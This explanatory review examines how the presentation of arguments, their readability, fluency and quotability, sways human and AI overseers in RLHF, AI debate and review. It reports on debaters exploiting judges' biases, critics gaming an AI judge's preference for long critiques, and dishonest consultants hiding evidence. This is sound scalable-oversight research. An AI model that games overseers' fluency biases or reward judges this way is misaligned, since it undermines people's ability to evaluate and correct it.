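# How the readability and quotability of arguments affect what human overseers of AI examine and reward

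## How people judge the arguments of AI systems

People who oversee AI systems rate answers, judge debates and review reports, and they usually can't check every claim. Much of what they read consists of arguments for or against an answer. Suppose an AI system says that a fare cut raised a town's bus ridership by 20 percent, citing passenger counts from January and July. A critic could object: "Ridership goes up every summer, so comparing January with July can't show what the fare cut did." The critic could also make the same objection this way: "Concerning the increase of passengers it must be remarked that the months which one has taken, January for the before and for the after July, are not of a same season, and since in summer the passengers are every year more, what the fare has done is from this comparison not to be seen."

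Both versions make the same correct objection. An overseer with a few minutes to spare might look up earlier summers after reading the first, but might skim past the second without checking anything. If the objection were one side of a contest, the choice of version could decide whether it won.

An argument's substance is what it claims, plus the evidence and reasoning it gives. Its presentation is everything that can change while the substance stays the same, such as wording, length, layout, tone and grammar. An overseer is anyone who rates, judges or reviews an AI system's output, and an overseer's engagement is the set of claims they check, question, quote or answer. Overseers can engage with different claims and still reach the same verdict.

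### Raters, judges and reviewers

A rater sees a prompt and two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. Developers use large numbers of these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a crucial tool for building the latest systems. The online edition, the *RLHF Book*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards those that score well. They use a reward model because people are too slow and too expensive to score all those answers.

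The statistical link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book:

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

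The formula has no term for a rater's reasons. A rater who prefers the crisp bus objection because it is easy to follow produces the same data as one who found it better argued. Lambert also points out in the RLHF Book that the chosen answer is often not correct. The rater only preferred it to the alternative shown, perhaps because it was clearer or safer.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge reads their arguments and picks a winner. The verdict can be used directly as the reward in training, so the judge is rewarding arguments, whereas a rater may be comparing other kinds of text, such as recipes or poems.

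A reviewer reads a finished document, such as a research paper or a safety report, and recommends whether to publish it, fund it or release the system, often with no rival text for comparison. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, consider a future in which AI agents run the experiments and write the assessments used to decide whether the next model is safe. People would evaluate that work roughly as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in such documents to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, because training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the others. This forecast does not depend on the AI agents having any ill intent.

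### Why overseers lean on how an argument reads

Sometimes the overseer knows less than the system. The *Cognitive Science* page of UK AISI's research agenda gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that it is hard to give useful feedback on a long report about public policy or an experiment without understanding the science or its implications.

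In other cases the overseer has no access to the source. Michael describes a common experimental design in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. People who supervise AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, can end up in much the same position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight means little unless the person can see independently what the agent did. It also stresses that the person has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, check the agent's choices and foresee the consequences, all at the same time.

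*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) links errors of judgement to the limits of human thinking under time pressure, while the outputs that people have to evaluate keep getting longer and more complex. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception by a model or an unsafe plan. Committees of three raters, working without help, were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and an AI model was right on 65.3 percent. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that both people and models get wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy in everyday rating.

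Help from an AI system did not reliably fix this. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, committee accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. The comparison was observational, so the rationales may not have caused the drop. But the drop is consistent with the worry that people find it hard to resist a plausible reason for a wrong answer when they cannot check it.

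An overseer who cannot check an argument's substance can still judge how it is written. According to UK AISI's agenda, people can judge how trustworthy an expert is from surface features like tone, confidence or crispness, even when they are not experts themselves. This may work tolerably well between people, because someone who understands a subject can often explain it plainly. It is less clear that it works for language models, which can produce a crisp sentence about nearly anything, and the agenda treats the existence of similar signals for them as an open question. Relying on these features can also lead overseers to dismiss a critic's correct objection because it is clumsily written.

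### The debate proposal

Debate is supposed to get correct verdicts from judges who could not have found the answer on their own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it out as a game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information.
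5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other side's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

Once training is over, the systems can stop after step 2 and just answer.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations about beaches, flights and prices. The debate follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both sides are strong and picked their best replies, that path is evidence about how the other paths would have ended.

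Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H. Alone, H answers a question q by computing H(q), and it can solve only fairly easy problems. If an AI system proposes a solution x for H to check, the question becomes whether some x makes H(q, x) accept. With a two-step debate it becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice wins if she has a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. If the number of steps can grow in line with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A weak judge could then supervise far stronger systems.

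In the original argument, the honest debater might also need to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that reduce this to a polynomial number. These protocols don't address how wording affects human readers, because H, the human judge in the theory, is assumed to process every statement correctly however it is worded.

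The 2018 experiment does not fill this gap either. Its judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was 59.4 percent accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent accurate when the players chose them. Pixels have no prose style, so the result applies only loosely to written argument.

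Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. They hope that, if the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

The claim holds only if a debater finds a good refutation and the judge sees that it succeeds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. The clumsy bus objection meets the first condition, but the judge might well not see that it succeeds.

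One reply is that training would cancel out any advantage from style, because both debaters gain from writing clearly and the honest one would learn to do so. That seems right for the bus example. It is less convincing where the truth is harder to state briefly than the lie, and Irving and colleagues themselves worry about arguments that depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. They also foresee a smaller version of the problem. Under their rules, a debater should win by showing that one of the opponent's points is misleading, but the judge may still believe another point because it was emotionally convincing.

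*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that a debater finds a "bug" in the human judge, as a player might exploit a bug in a game. The stakes are higher when a developer relies on debate to argue that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Irving and colleagues, 2025) rests such an argument on four claims, the second of which is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. Judges who reward style over substance would undermine that claim.

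### Are people good enough as judges?

A year after the debate proposal, Irving and Amanda Askell asked in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They noted that machine learning research alone could not answer the question. They picture debate as an amplifier that improves the judgments of someone who drops biases once they are pointed out, but worsens those of someone who happily accepts misleading evidence, because the best strategy against such a judge is to supply more of it. This suggests that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people fall on.

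Language models in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters and studying the judge first. One of their informal trials shows how a debate can go wrong without clever trickery. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, one of them lying, and the lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert did not know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to correct. In the next trial the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw that debate identified the honest side, though they offer the transcript only as an illustration.

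They also asked whether some styles of debate are easier to judge than others. People might judge calm, factual statements more accurately than emotional ones, or the reverse, and developers could then require AI debaters to use the better style. They treated presentation as something developers can design, whereas most later work treats it as a source of error.

Another suggestion is to use several judges, but Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only when its members make different mistakes. If most people like smooth prose, adding jurors would not average out that preference.

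Later experiments on Irving and Askell's question have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges became more accurate after reading debates. Liu and colleagues found that changing one side's rhetoric moved people's verdicts towards that side.

### Consultancy and AI judges

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for testing whether debate helps. A single AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenters choose to be right half of the time and wrong the other half. The judge asks questions for a fixed number of rounds and then decides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the setup as a worst-case stand-in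 for RLHF, where the person giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant so often has to defend a falsehood. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, explain that a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot know whether none exists or whether a dishonest consultant is hiding it. With no opponent to raise the bus objection in either wording, the judge has to think of it.

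An AI judge is a language model that gives the verdict in place of a person, and lower cost is a large part of its appeal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as potentially brittle or exploitable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges as stand-ins for people, which let them run about five million model generations. AI judges can also supply the training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind had one copy of a model solve a mathematics problem and another copy criticize the solution, then asked a weaker model for a verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. They had to limit the length of the critiques because critics had learned to exploit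 the judge's bias towards long ones. AI judges are an uncertain substitute for human ones. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading a debate, but most of the AI judges did not, and some became less accurate.

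## When a preference for readable arguments is a bias

An AI judge's preference for long critiques is easy to call a bias, because extra length doesn't make a criticism correct. A preference for readable arguments is harder to classify, because readers can have good reasons for it. People also use "readable" for several properties, so it matters which one readers are responding to.

### Readability, fluency, concision and quotability

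Readability is how easily a text's intended reader can read and understand it. Processing fluency is how easy the text feels to a particular reader while reading it. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of recognizing what is on the page, from conceptual fluency, which concerns meaning. A pale grey font, for example, lowers perceptual fluency without changing the words. Concision is how few words a text uses to convey its substance. Quotability is how well a passage makes its point out of context.

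Arguments are often concise without being easy to follow, or the reverse. A critic of the bus study could say "The base is off", but those four words will confuse anyone who isn't already thinking about baselines. A full page explaining the passenger counts month by month may be very easy to follow.

Most people would find jargon such as "Intra-annual periodicity in modal demand confounds the pre-post contrast" hard to read, though a transport statistician might not. A lay judge might struggle with the sentence and still side with the critic because it sounds expert. Overseers can therefore reward presentation without rewarding readability, and an experiment has to allow for the possibility that readability raises or lowers an argument's reward.

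A supporter of the fare cut might reply, "Cheap fares fill buses." The slogan is easy to quote because it makes sense without context, but it contains no evidence and ignores the seasons. The reply "They don't, for the reason I gave about July" could be perfectly clear to someone following the argument, but it would be useless as a quotation because the reason is given elsewhere.

Presentation is hardest to separate from substance in examples, because the same sentence can illustrate a point, which is presentation, and supply evidence for it, which is substance. Readers don't keep the two apart either. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Readability Reconsidered* that researchers use "readability" to mean surface difficulty, the organization of a text, or style and information content combined. They also analysed the reasons people gave for placing 90 explanations written by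 GPT-4 at elementary, high school or graduate level. Wording was the most common reason, but people also mentioned examples, the amount of detail and whether the topic belonged in a school curriculum. An overseer who calls one argument "clearer" may therefore partly mean that it had more content.

### What a readability formula measures

Readability formulas avoid this problem by counting only surface features. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs, comes from research for the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 enlisted personnel passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. They set a passage's grade at the reading level where half the readers could fill at least 35 percent of the gaps. They then fitted an equation to the results for 18 passages:

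grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The clear version of the bus objection ("Ridership goes up every summer, so comparing January with July can't show what the fare cut did") is one sentence of 17 words and 27 syllables, counting "every" as two. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 6.63 + 18.74 − 15.59, or 9.8. The clumsy version, which begins "Concerning the increase of passengers it must be remarked", is one sentence of 54 words and 75 syllables. Its grade is 21.06 + 16.39 − 15.59, or 21.9.

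The formula ranks the two versions correctly, but only because the clumsy version has a longer sentence. Its words are shorter on average. Changing its last two commas to full stops lowers its grade to 7.8, below the clear version's, but leaves it just as awkward. Reversing the order of the words in the clear version turns it into nonsense but leaves its grade at 9.8. "The base is off" scores −2.2, which is below first-grade level.

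*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) describes the classical readability formulas as insensitive to the depth of a sentence's grammar, the links between sentences and the density of ideas. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight formulas with human ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, and the correlation for Flesch-Kincaid was only 0.16. The best language model they tested reached 0.56. The formulas also don't account for whether a text explains its terms. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and immediately explained it as a very serious lung disease. People rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above.

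*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how readable people rate a text from how well they understand it and how easily they read it. The study tracked the eyes of 638 adults as they read news articles in original and simplified versions. Simplification sped up non-native English speakers more than native speakers, cutting the time spent on each word by about 32 milliseconds compared with 12. Readability formulas and leading language models were both poor at predicting where reading would get easier. Simple properties of the words, especially how unexpected each word was given the words before it, usually predicted this better.

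A better readability score doesn't guarantee a more understandable text. In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) simplified the words and sentences of eight test passages, which lowered their average grade level from 11.3 to 5.5. In five experiments with Navy recruits, the revisions made almost no practical difference to comprehension, except that weaker readers did better with simpler vocabulary when they answered questions after the passage was taken away. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that good writers may use short words and also organize their material well and give examples. If so, short words predict comprehension in ordinary texts without causing much of it, and they stop predicting it once somebody edits for short words alone.

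### Is clarity evidence of truth?

Clarity could be the same sort of cue to correctness. An overseer who can't check an argument faces a version of the novice/expert problem, which is how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts is more credible (Goldman, 2001, *Experts*). *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad approaches. The novice can try to settle the issue directly, which is unpromising because the experts know so much more, or try to judge how reliable each expert is.

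Clear writing seems relevant to judging whether a writer is reliable. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people who genuinely understand something can see more connections, produce new explanations and communicate what they know. Judges also have a reason to favour clarity regardless of the writer's competence, because they can't check a claim they can't follow, and giving credit to such claims would encourage debaters to be obscure. If a judge has two objections to check and only a few minutes, it may be sensible to start with the clearer one because it takes less time, but it would be a mistake to treat the other as refuted when it hasn't been checked.

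However, wording depends on many things besides understanding. The clumsy bus objection could easily come from a good statistician writing in a second language. Training in writing and time spent polishing improve an argument's wording whether or not it is right. Nguyen is mainly concerned that readers use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. He considers this a reasonable habit for people with limited time, but one that others can exploit, and he notes that manipulators have an advantage because they don't have to be accurate. In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) argues that philosophers have concentrated on favourable cases, where the feeling that something is clearly true may justify believing it, and that the same feeling can also do damage.

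Both sides can be right about different situations. Suppose that half of all objections are correct, and that a judge can see only whether an objection is clear or clumsy. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a clear one is correct:

odds after reading = odds before × P(clear | correct) ÷ P(clear | wrong)

If 80 percent of correct objections are clear but only 40 percent of wrong ones are, then knowing that an objection is clear raises the odds that it is correct from 1:1 to 2:1, or a 67 percent chance. The table compares this case with two other invented ones. Its last column shows how often a judge would be right if they accepted every clear objection and rejected every clumsy one.

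| Situation | Correct objections that are clear | Wrong objections that are clear | Chance that a clear objection is correct | Accuracy of trusting clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity tracks correctness | 80% | 40% | 67% | 70% |
| Every writer can produce clarity | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| The wrong side polishes harder | 80% | 95% | 46% | 42.5% |

A judge who learned to trust clarity in the first situation and still trusts it in the second will do no better than chance. The judge will also underrate the few clumsily written objections that remain, judging them 25 percent likely to be correct when the true figure is 50 percent. Peer reviewers may already be in this position, now that anyone can have a language model polish a paper. The third situation could arise in a debate if the side with the weaker case has little to rely on except wording.

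A preference for readable arguments is a bias when it treats clarity as stronger evidence of correctness than it is. An overseer who has fully checked an argument should give its clarity no weight in judging whether it is correct, because the check has already settled that.

### Matched versions

The cleanest way to measure how much weight overseers give to presentation is to write two versions of a text, with the same substance but different presentation, and randomly assign each overseer to read one. Any average difference in what the two groups check or conclude is an effect of presentation. Comparing the readable arguments overseers see with the unreadable ones doesn't isolate this effect, because the readable ones may also be better.

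Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, apply this logic to reward models. They define the effect of an attribute, such as length or complexity, as

effect = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

where X is the prompt, Y(1) is an answer with the attribute, Y(0) is the same answer without it, R is the reward model's score and E is the average over many cases. For human overseers, R could be a verdict or the number of claims they check.

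To measure how one attribute of a text affects its reward score, researchers need a version that differs only in that attribute, which is hard to produce. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only one attribute of each text, but it also corrected typos. One film review full of typos scored −7.6. A rewrite meant to change only whether the review began with a vowel scored −5.6, and the score stayed at −5.6 when the model changed the opening back, so the gain came from the corrected typos. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts have had their typos removed. Measured this way, length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested.

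Their correction assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and that these changes add to the score independently of the attribute. That seems plausible for typos, but less so for clarity. Someone who clarifies a muddled sentence has to decide what it meant, and may supply a step the original lacked. An editor of the clumsy bus objection, for example, might add a new suggestion, "Compare July with last July instead". Someone who makes a clear sentence clumsy has no similar reason to add a step, so the unwanted changes wouldn't cancel out.

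Rewrites can also lose content. For the texts that Gruteke Klein and colleagues used in their eye-tracking study, experienced language teachers had cut the average paragraph from 120 words to 97. The comprehension questions can be answered from either version, but the shorter one may lack details that no question covers. A rewrite also usually changes vocabulary, sentence length and tone together, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an effect. Duffy and U'Ren partly addressed this by simplifying words and sentences separately as well as together.

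An experiment can't settle whether a preference for clear arguments is a bias, even if it compares versions that differ only in clarity. In the table's first situation, a judge who can't check anything is right to trust a clear objection more, and can't know that an experimenter also wrote a clumsy version with the same substance. The experiment measures how strongly judges respond to clarity, but whether they respond too strongly depends on how well clarity correlates with correctness in the arguments they normally see.

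### The worry in four premises

The concern about overseers of AI therefore needs more than evidence that people like clear writing. It rests on four premises:

1. Overseers respond to presentation, so matched versions of an argument lead them to check different claims or reach different verdicts.
2. Presentation is a poor guide to truth in the cases where overseers rely on it.
3. An opponent's reply does not cancel the effect.
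4. Training on the overseers' verdicts amplifies it.

If all four conditions hold, training will favour systems that argue attractively over systems that argue correctly, at least where the two conflict. If overseers respond to presentation but presentation is a good guide to truth, their preference makes them more accurate, and removing it would do harm.

The premise about replies matters mainly for debate, since a rater or reviewer often sees no opponent. In a debate, the honest side can point out that "Cheap fares fill buses" contains no evidence. But if the honest side writes clumsily, its reply has the same disadvantage as its original argument.

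Training can amplify a slight preference into a consistent habit. Suppose raters choose the crisper of two equally correct answers 55 percent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the crisper answer then scores only 0.2 points higher. Training a language model to maximize that score favors crispness in every answer, unless something else in the score offsets the advantage.

This would also change how well presentation indicates correctness. An early model might write clearly about what it knows and badly about what it doesn't, which would make clarity a fair guide to correctness. As training teaches the model to write clearly about everything, its overseers move from the table's first situation towards the second, and preferring clear answers stops helping them pick correct ones.

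## Why easy reading is taken for truth

A reader who can't check a claim may believe it partly because it was easy to read. Psychologists usually explain this with the fluency account. When a reader processes a text with little effort, they notice a feeling of ease, called processing fluency. They then attribute that ease to the text itself and conclude that it is true, that they have seen it before, or that its author knows the subject.

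### How ease turns into belief

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists things that make information easier to process, including strong contrast between print and background, legible handwriting, a clear font and a familiar accent. None of these makes a claim more likely to be true, but the ease they produce feels much like the ease of reading something that fits what one already knows. "Ridership goes up every summer" is easy to read because the words are short, and perhaps also because the reader has noticed that travel is seasonal. Few readers could say how much each contributed.

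It is often reasonable to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) of a large meta-analysis, one reviewer objected to treating every such inference as an error. Text that is easy to read also tends to be coherent, to match social consensus and to agree with what the reader knows. According to the reviewer, the problem is that people don't notice where the ease came from, so they treat ease that comes from a readable font as if it came from coherence.

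People may learn from experience to link easy reading with truth. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, describe experiments in which psychologist Christian Unkelbach first confirmed that people more often judge statements true when they are shown in high contrast. When he added a training phase in which the hard-to-read statements tended to be true, the preference reversed. Overseers who regularly found out which arguments had been right might likewise learn how far to trust clarity, but many never find out.

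Mood may also play a part. One theory holds that unexpected ease causes a brief pleasant feeling, which people then use in quick judgements. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) tested this in *Is it all about the feeling?* by falsely telling some participants that hidden images between the statements could affect their mood. These participants could attribute any pleasant feeling to the images, and ease had less effect on their judgements.

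Ease can also make people surer of their judgements. In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) analysed 29,490 judgements from 247 people, who were more confident about statements they had seen before, true or false. The 2021 paper suggests that such confidence could stop people from looking for more information. If so, people would scrutinise a fluent argument less as well as believe it more, but these experiments measured confidence, not what people went on to check.

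### Contrast, rhyme and long words

The best-known test of the account is Reber and Schwarz (1999), *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, in which 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white background, some in easily seen blue or red and others in fainter green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict and the clearer ones more often.

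The effect was small. On average, clear statements scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than faint ones (d = 0.13). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen clear statement would outscore a randomly chosen faint one about 54 percent of the time.

Even this estimate may be too high. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which text contrast had no effect on truth judgements, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. A sudden switch from hard to easy text did not raise belief either, though some fluency theorists expect it to. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

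Rhyme is closer to the kind of presentation an arguer can choose. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) compared unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", with versions that had the same meaning but didn't rhyme ("alcohol unmasks"). People judged the rhyming sayings more accurate, as the review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* also reports. The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. People could evidently discount some of the effect once they knew what to look for, but that is harder to know with a well-written paragraph than with a rhyme.

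Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4 percent admitted to having complicated the language of an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments in which each student judged one version of a short text. In the first, he took extracts from graduate-school application essays and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated how sure they were, and the two answers were combined into a score from −7 to 7. The other scores in the table are ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

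| What made one version harder | Students | Easier version | Harder version | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in application essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes | 39 | 6.5 with his name, 4.7 without | 5.6 with his name, 4.0 without | 0.06 |
| Original long words in a sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| A hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
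| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

When Oppenheimer used the thesaurus to shorten the words in the sociology abstract, ratings went up. This answers an objection to the first experiment, that the long-word essays may simply have been worse because a thesaurus can pick words that don't quite fit.

The statistics are weaker than the paper's conclusion that the effect is "extremely robust" would suggest. The last column gives p, the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least this large. Researchers usually want p below 0.05, and Oppenheimer reports that all five results met that standard. Recalculating p from his test statistics, without assuming in advance which version would do better, gives values of about 0.05 or higher for the first four. Four differences in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one alone, but the true effect could be much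 smaller than these samples suggest.

His evidence that reading difficulty caused the lower ratings is also mixed. For the application essays, how hard students said the text was to read accounted for much of the effect of long words. The same analysis was inconclusive for the Descartes translations and the sociology abstract.

### Repetition

Repetition is the most thoroughly studied source of ease. In a typical experiment, people read some statements and later judge the truth of both old and new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies, which had 31,184 participants in all. After correcting for small studies tending to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by g = 0.37. Like d, g is measured in standard deviations, and 0.37 means that a repeated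 statement would outscore a new one about 60 percent of the time.

The effect varied a lot between studies, and Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of the 182 as having a low risk of bias, mostly because the others had not registered their plans in advance. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones, but smaller for news headlines, at 0.17. Paraphrases worked at least as well as exact repetition, so an arguer could benefit from restating a point in new words. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) extends the finding from statements to their sources.

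Fluency may not be the whole explanation. According to the rival referential theory, people judge a statement by how many related ideas they have in memory and how well those ideas fit together. Repetition strengthens the links between the ideas. A reader who repeatedly reads that cheap fares fill buses comes to connect cheap fares with full buses, so the claim seems true. Ye and colleagues treat the two theories as compatible.

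Plain wording can make a new argument easy to read even if the reader has never connected its ideas before. If such connections account for much of the effect in repetition experiments, 0.37 is a poor estimate of the effect of plain wording. Comparing repetition with colour contrast doesn't help much either, because, as the reviewer in the *Peer Review File* pointed out, researchers would have to make the two feel equally easy before concluding that one kind of fluency matters more.

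### Do hard fonts make people think harder?

Difficult text might make readers slow down and reason more carefully, in which case the clumsy bus objection could get a more thoughtful reading than the clear one. A well-known experiment seemed to show this effect. Participants answered trick questions, for which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and did better when the questions were in a hard-to-read font. According to Antes and colleagues, the proposed explanation is that the difficulty prompted people to reconsider their intuitive answers.

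The result didn't hold up when Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. They found that hard fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved, and no benefit at any level of cognitive ability or in any experimental setting they examined. Hard fonts did slow people down slightly. Aktepe and Heck's participants also took longer over low-contrast statements without judging them differently.

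Antes and colleagues mention doubts about whether hard-to-read fonts improve memory, since any benefit may come from the text looking unusual. Overseers who spend longer on an awkwardly worded argument may therefore just be decoding it.

### When readers discount ease

Readers can sometimes tell that a text is hard to read for reasons unrelated to its argument. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, some students received a faint, streaky copy of an application essay from a printer low on toner. They rated its author as more intelligent than students with a normal copy did. Oppenheimer thinks they saw why the page was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. The clumsy wording of the bus objection has no such outside cause, and readers can easily blame it on the critic.

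The toner experiment had only 27 students, so it is weak evidence that people overcorrect. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, found no sign of overcorrection when they warned participants that repetition can make statements seem true. In their first experiment, the warning had no significant effect. In the second, they added reminders and questions to make sure people had understood, and the warning then reduced the effect of repetition without removing it.

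People may find it harder still to correct for ease when they can't see how it affects them. *Make It Short and Easy* (Silva, Chrobot and colleagues, 2017) reports ten experiments in which 608 people rated how far they would trust sellers on eBay. Some sellers had easy usernames, such as "SIBU", and others had difficult ones, such as "VLEGTIQCLAPL". In the first experiment, sellers with easy names averaged 5.18 out of 10 and those with difficult names 3.97. A good star rating rather than a poor one added 1.75 points, so the name had about two-thirds as much effect as the rating. The instructions had told people to pay attention to the usernames, which may have exaggerated the effect of the names. But in another experiment, participants who were asked to correct for the names couldn't do it.

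Researchers disagree about how much knowledge protects people from believing repeated falsehoods. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, by Fazio and colleagues (2015), reported that repetition raised belief even in statements participants knew were false, and concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency when they could have used what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. A model in which people consult their knowledge first did about as well on the older data as one in which fluency comes first, and clearly better on data from two new experiments.

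The first of the new experiments compared true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the obvious ones. In the second, participants saw a helpful or irrelevant hint before each statement. The helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made people much better at telling true from false, but repetition had as much effect as it did after irrelevant hints. Knowledge seems to weaken the effect of ease on judgments of truth, but it doesn't reliably remove it.

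More time to decide doesn't seem to reduce the effect of repetition either. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between people who had a few seconds to judge a statement and people who had unlimited time. What people did when they first encountered a statement mattered much more. The later effect of repetition was only 0.10 if they had judged the statement's truth straight away, compared with 0.42 if they had done an unrelated task. Signs that a statement was false, such as corrections or an unreliable source, made repeated statements less believable than new ones on average.

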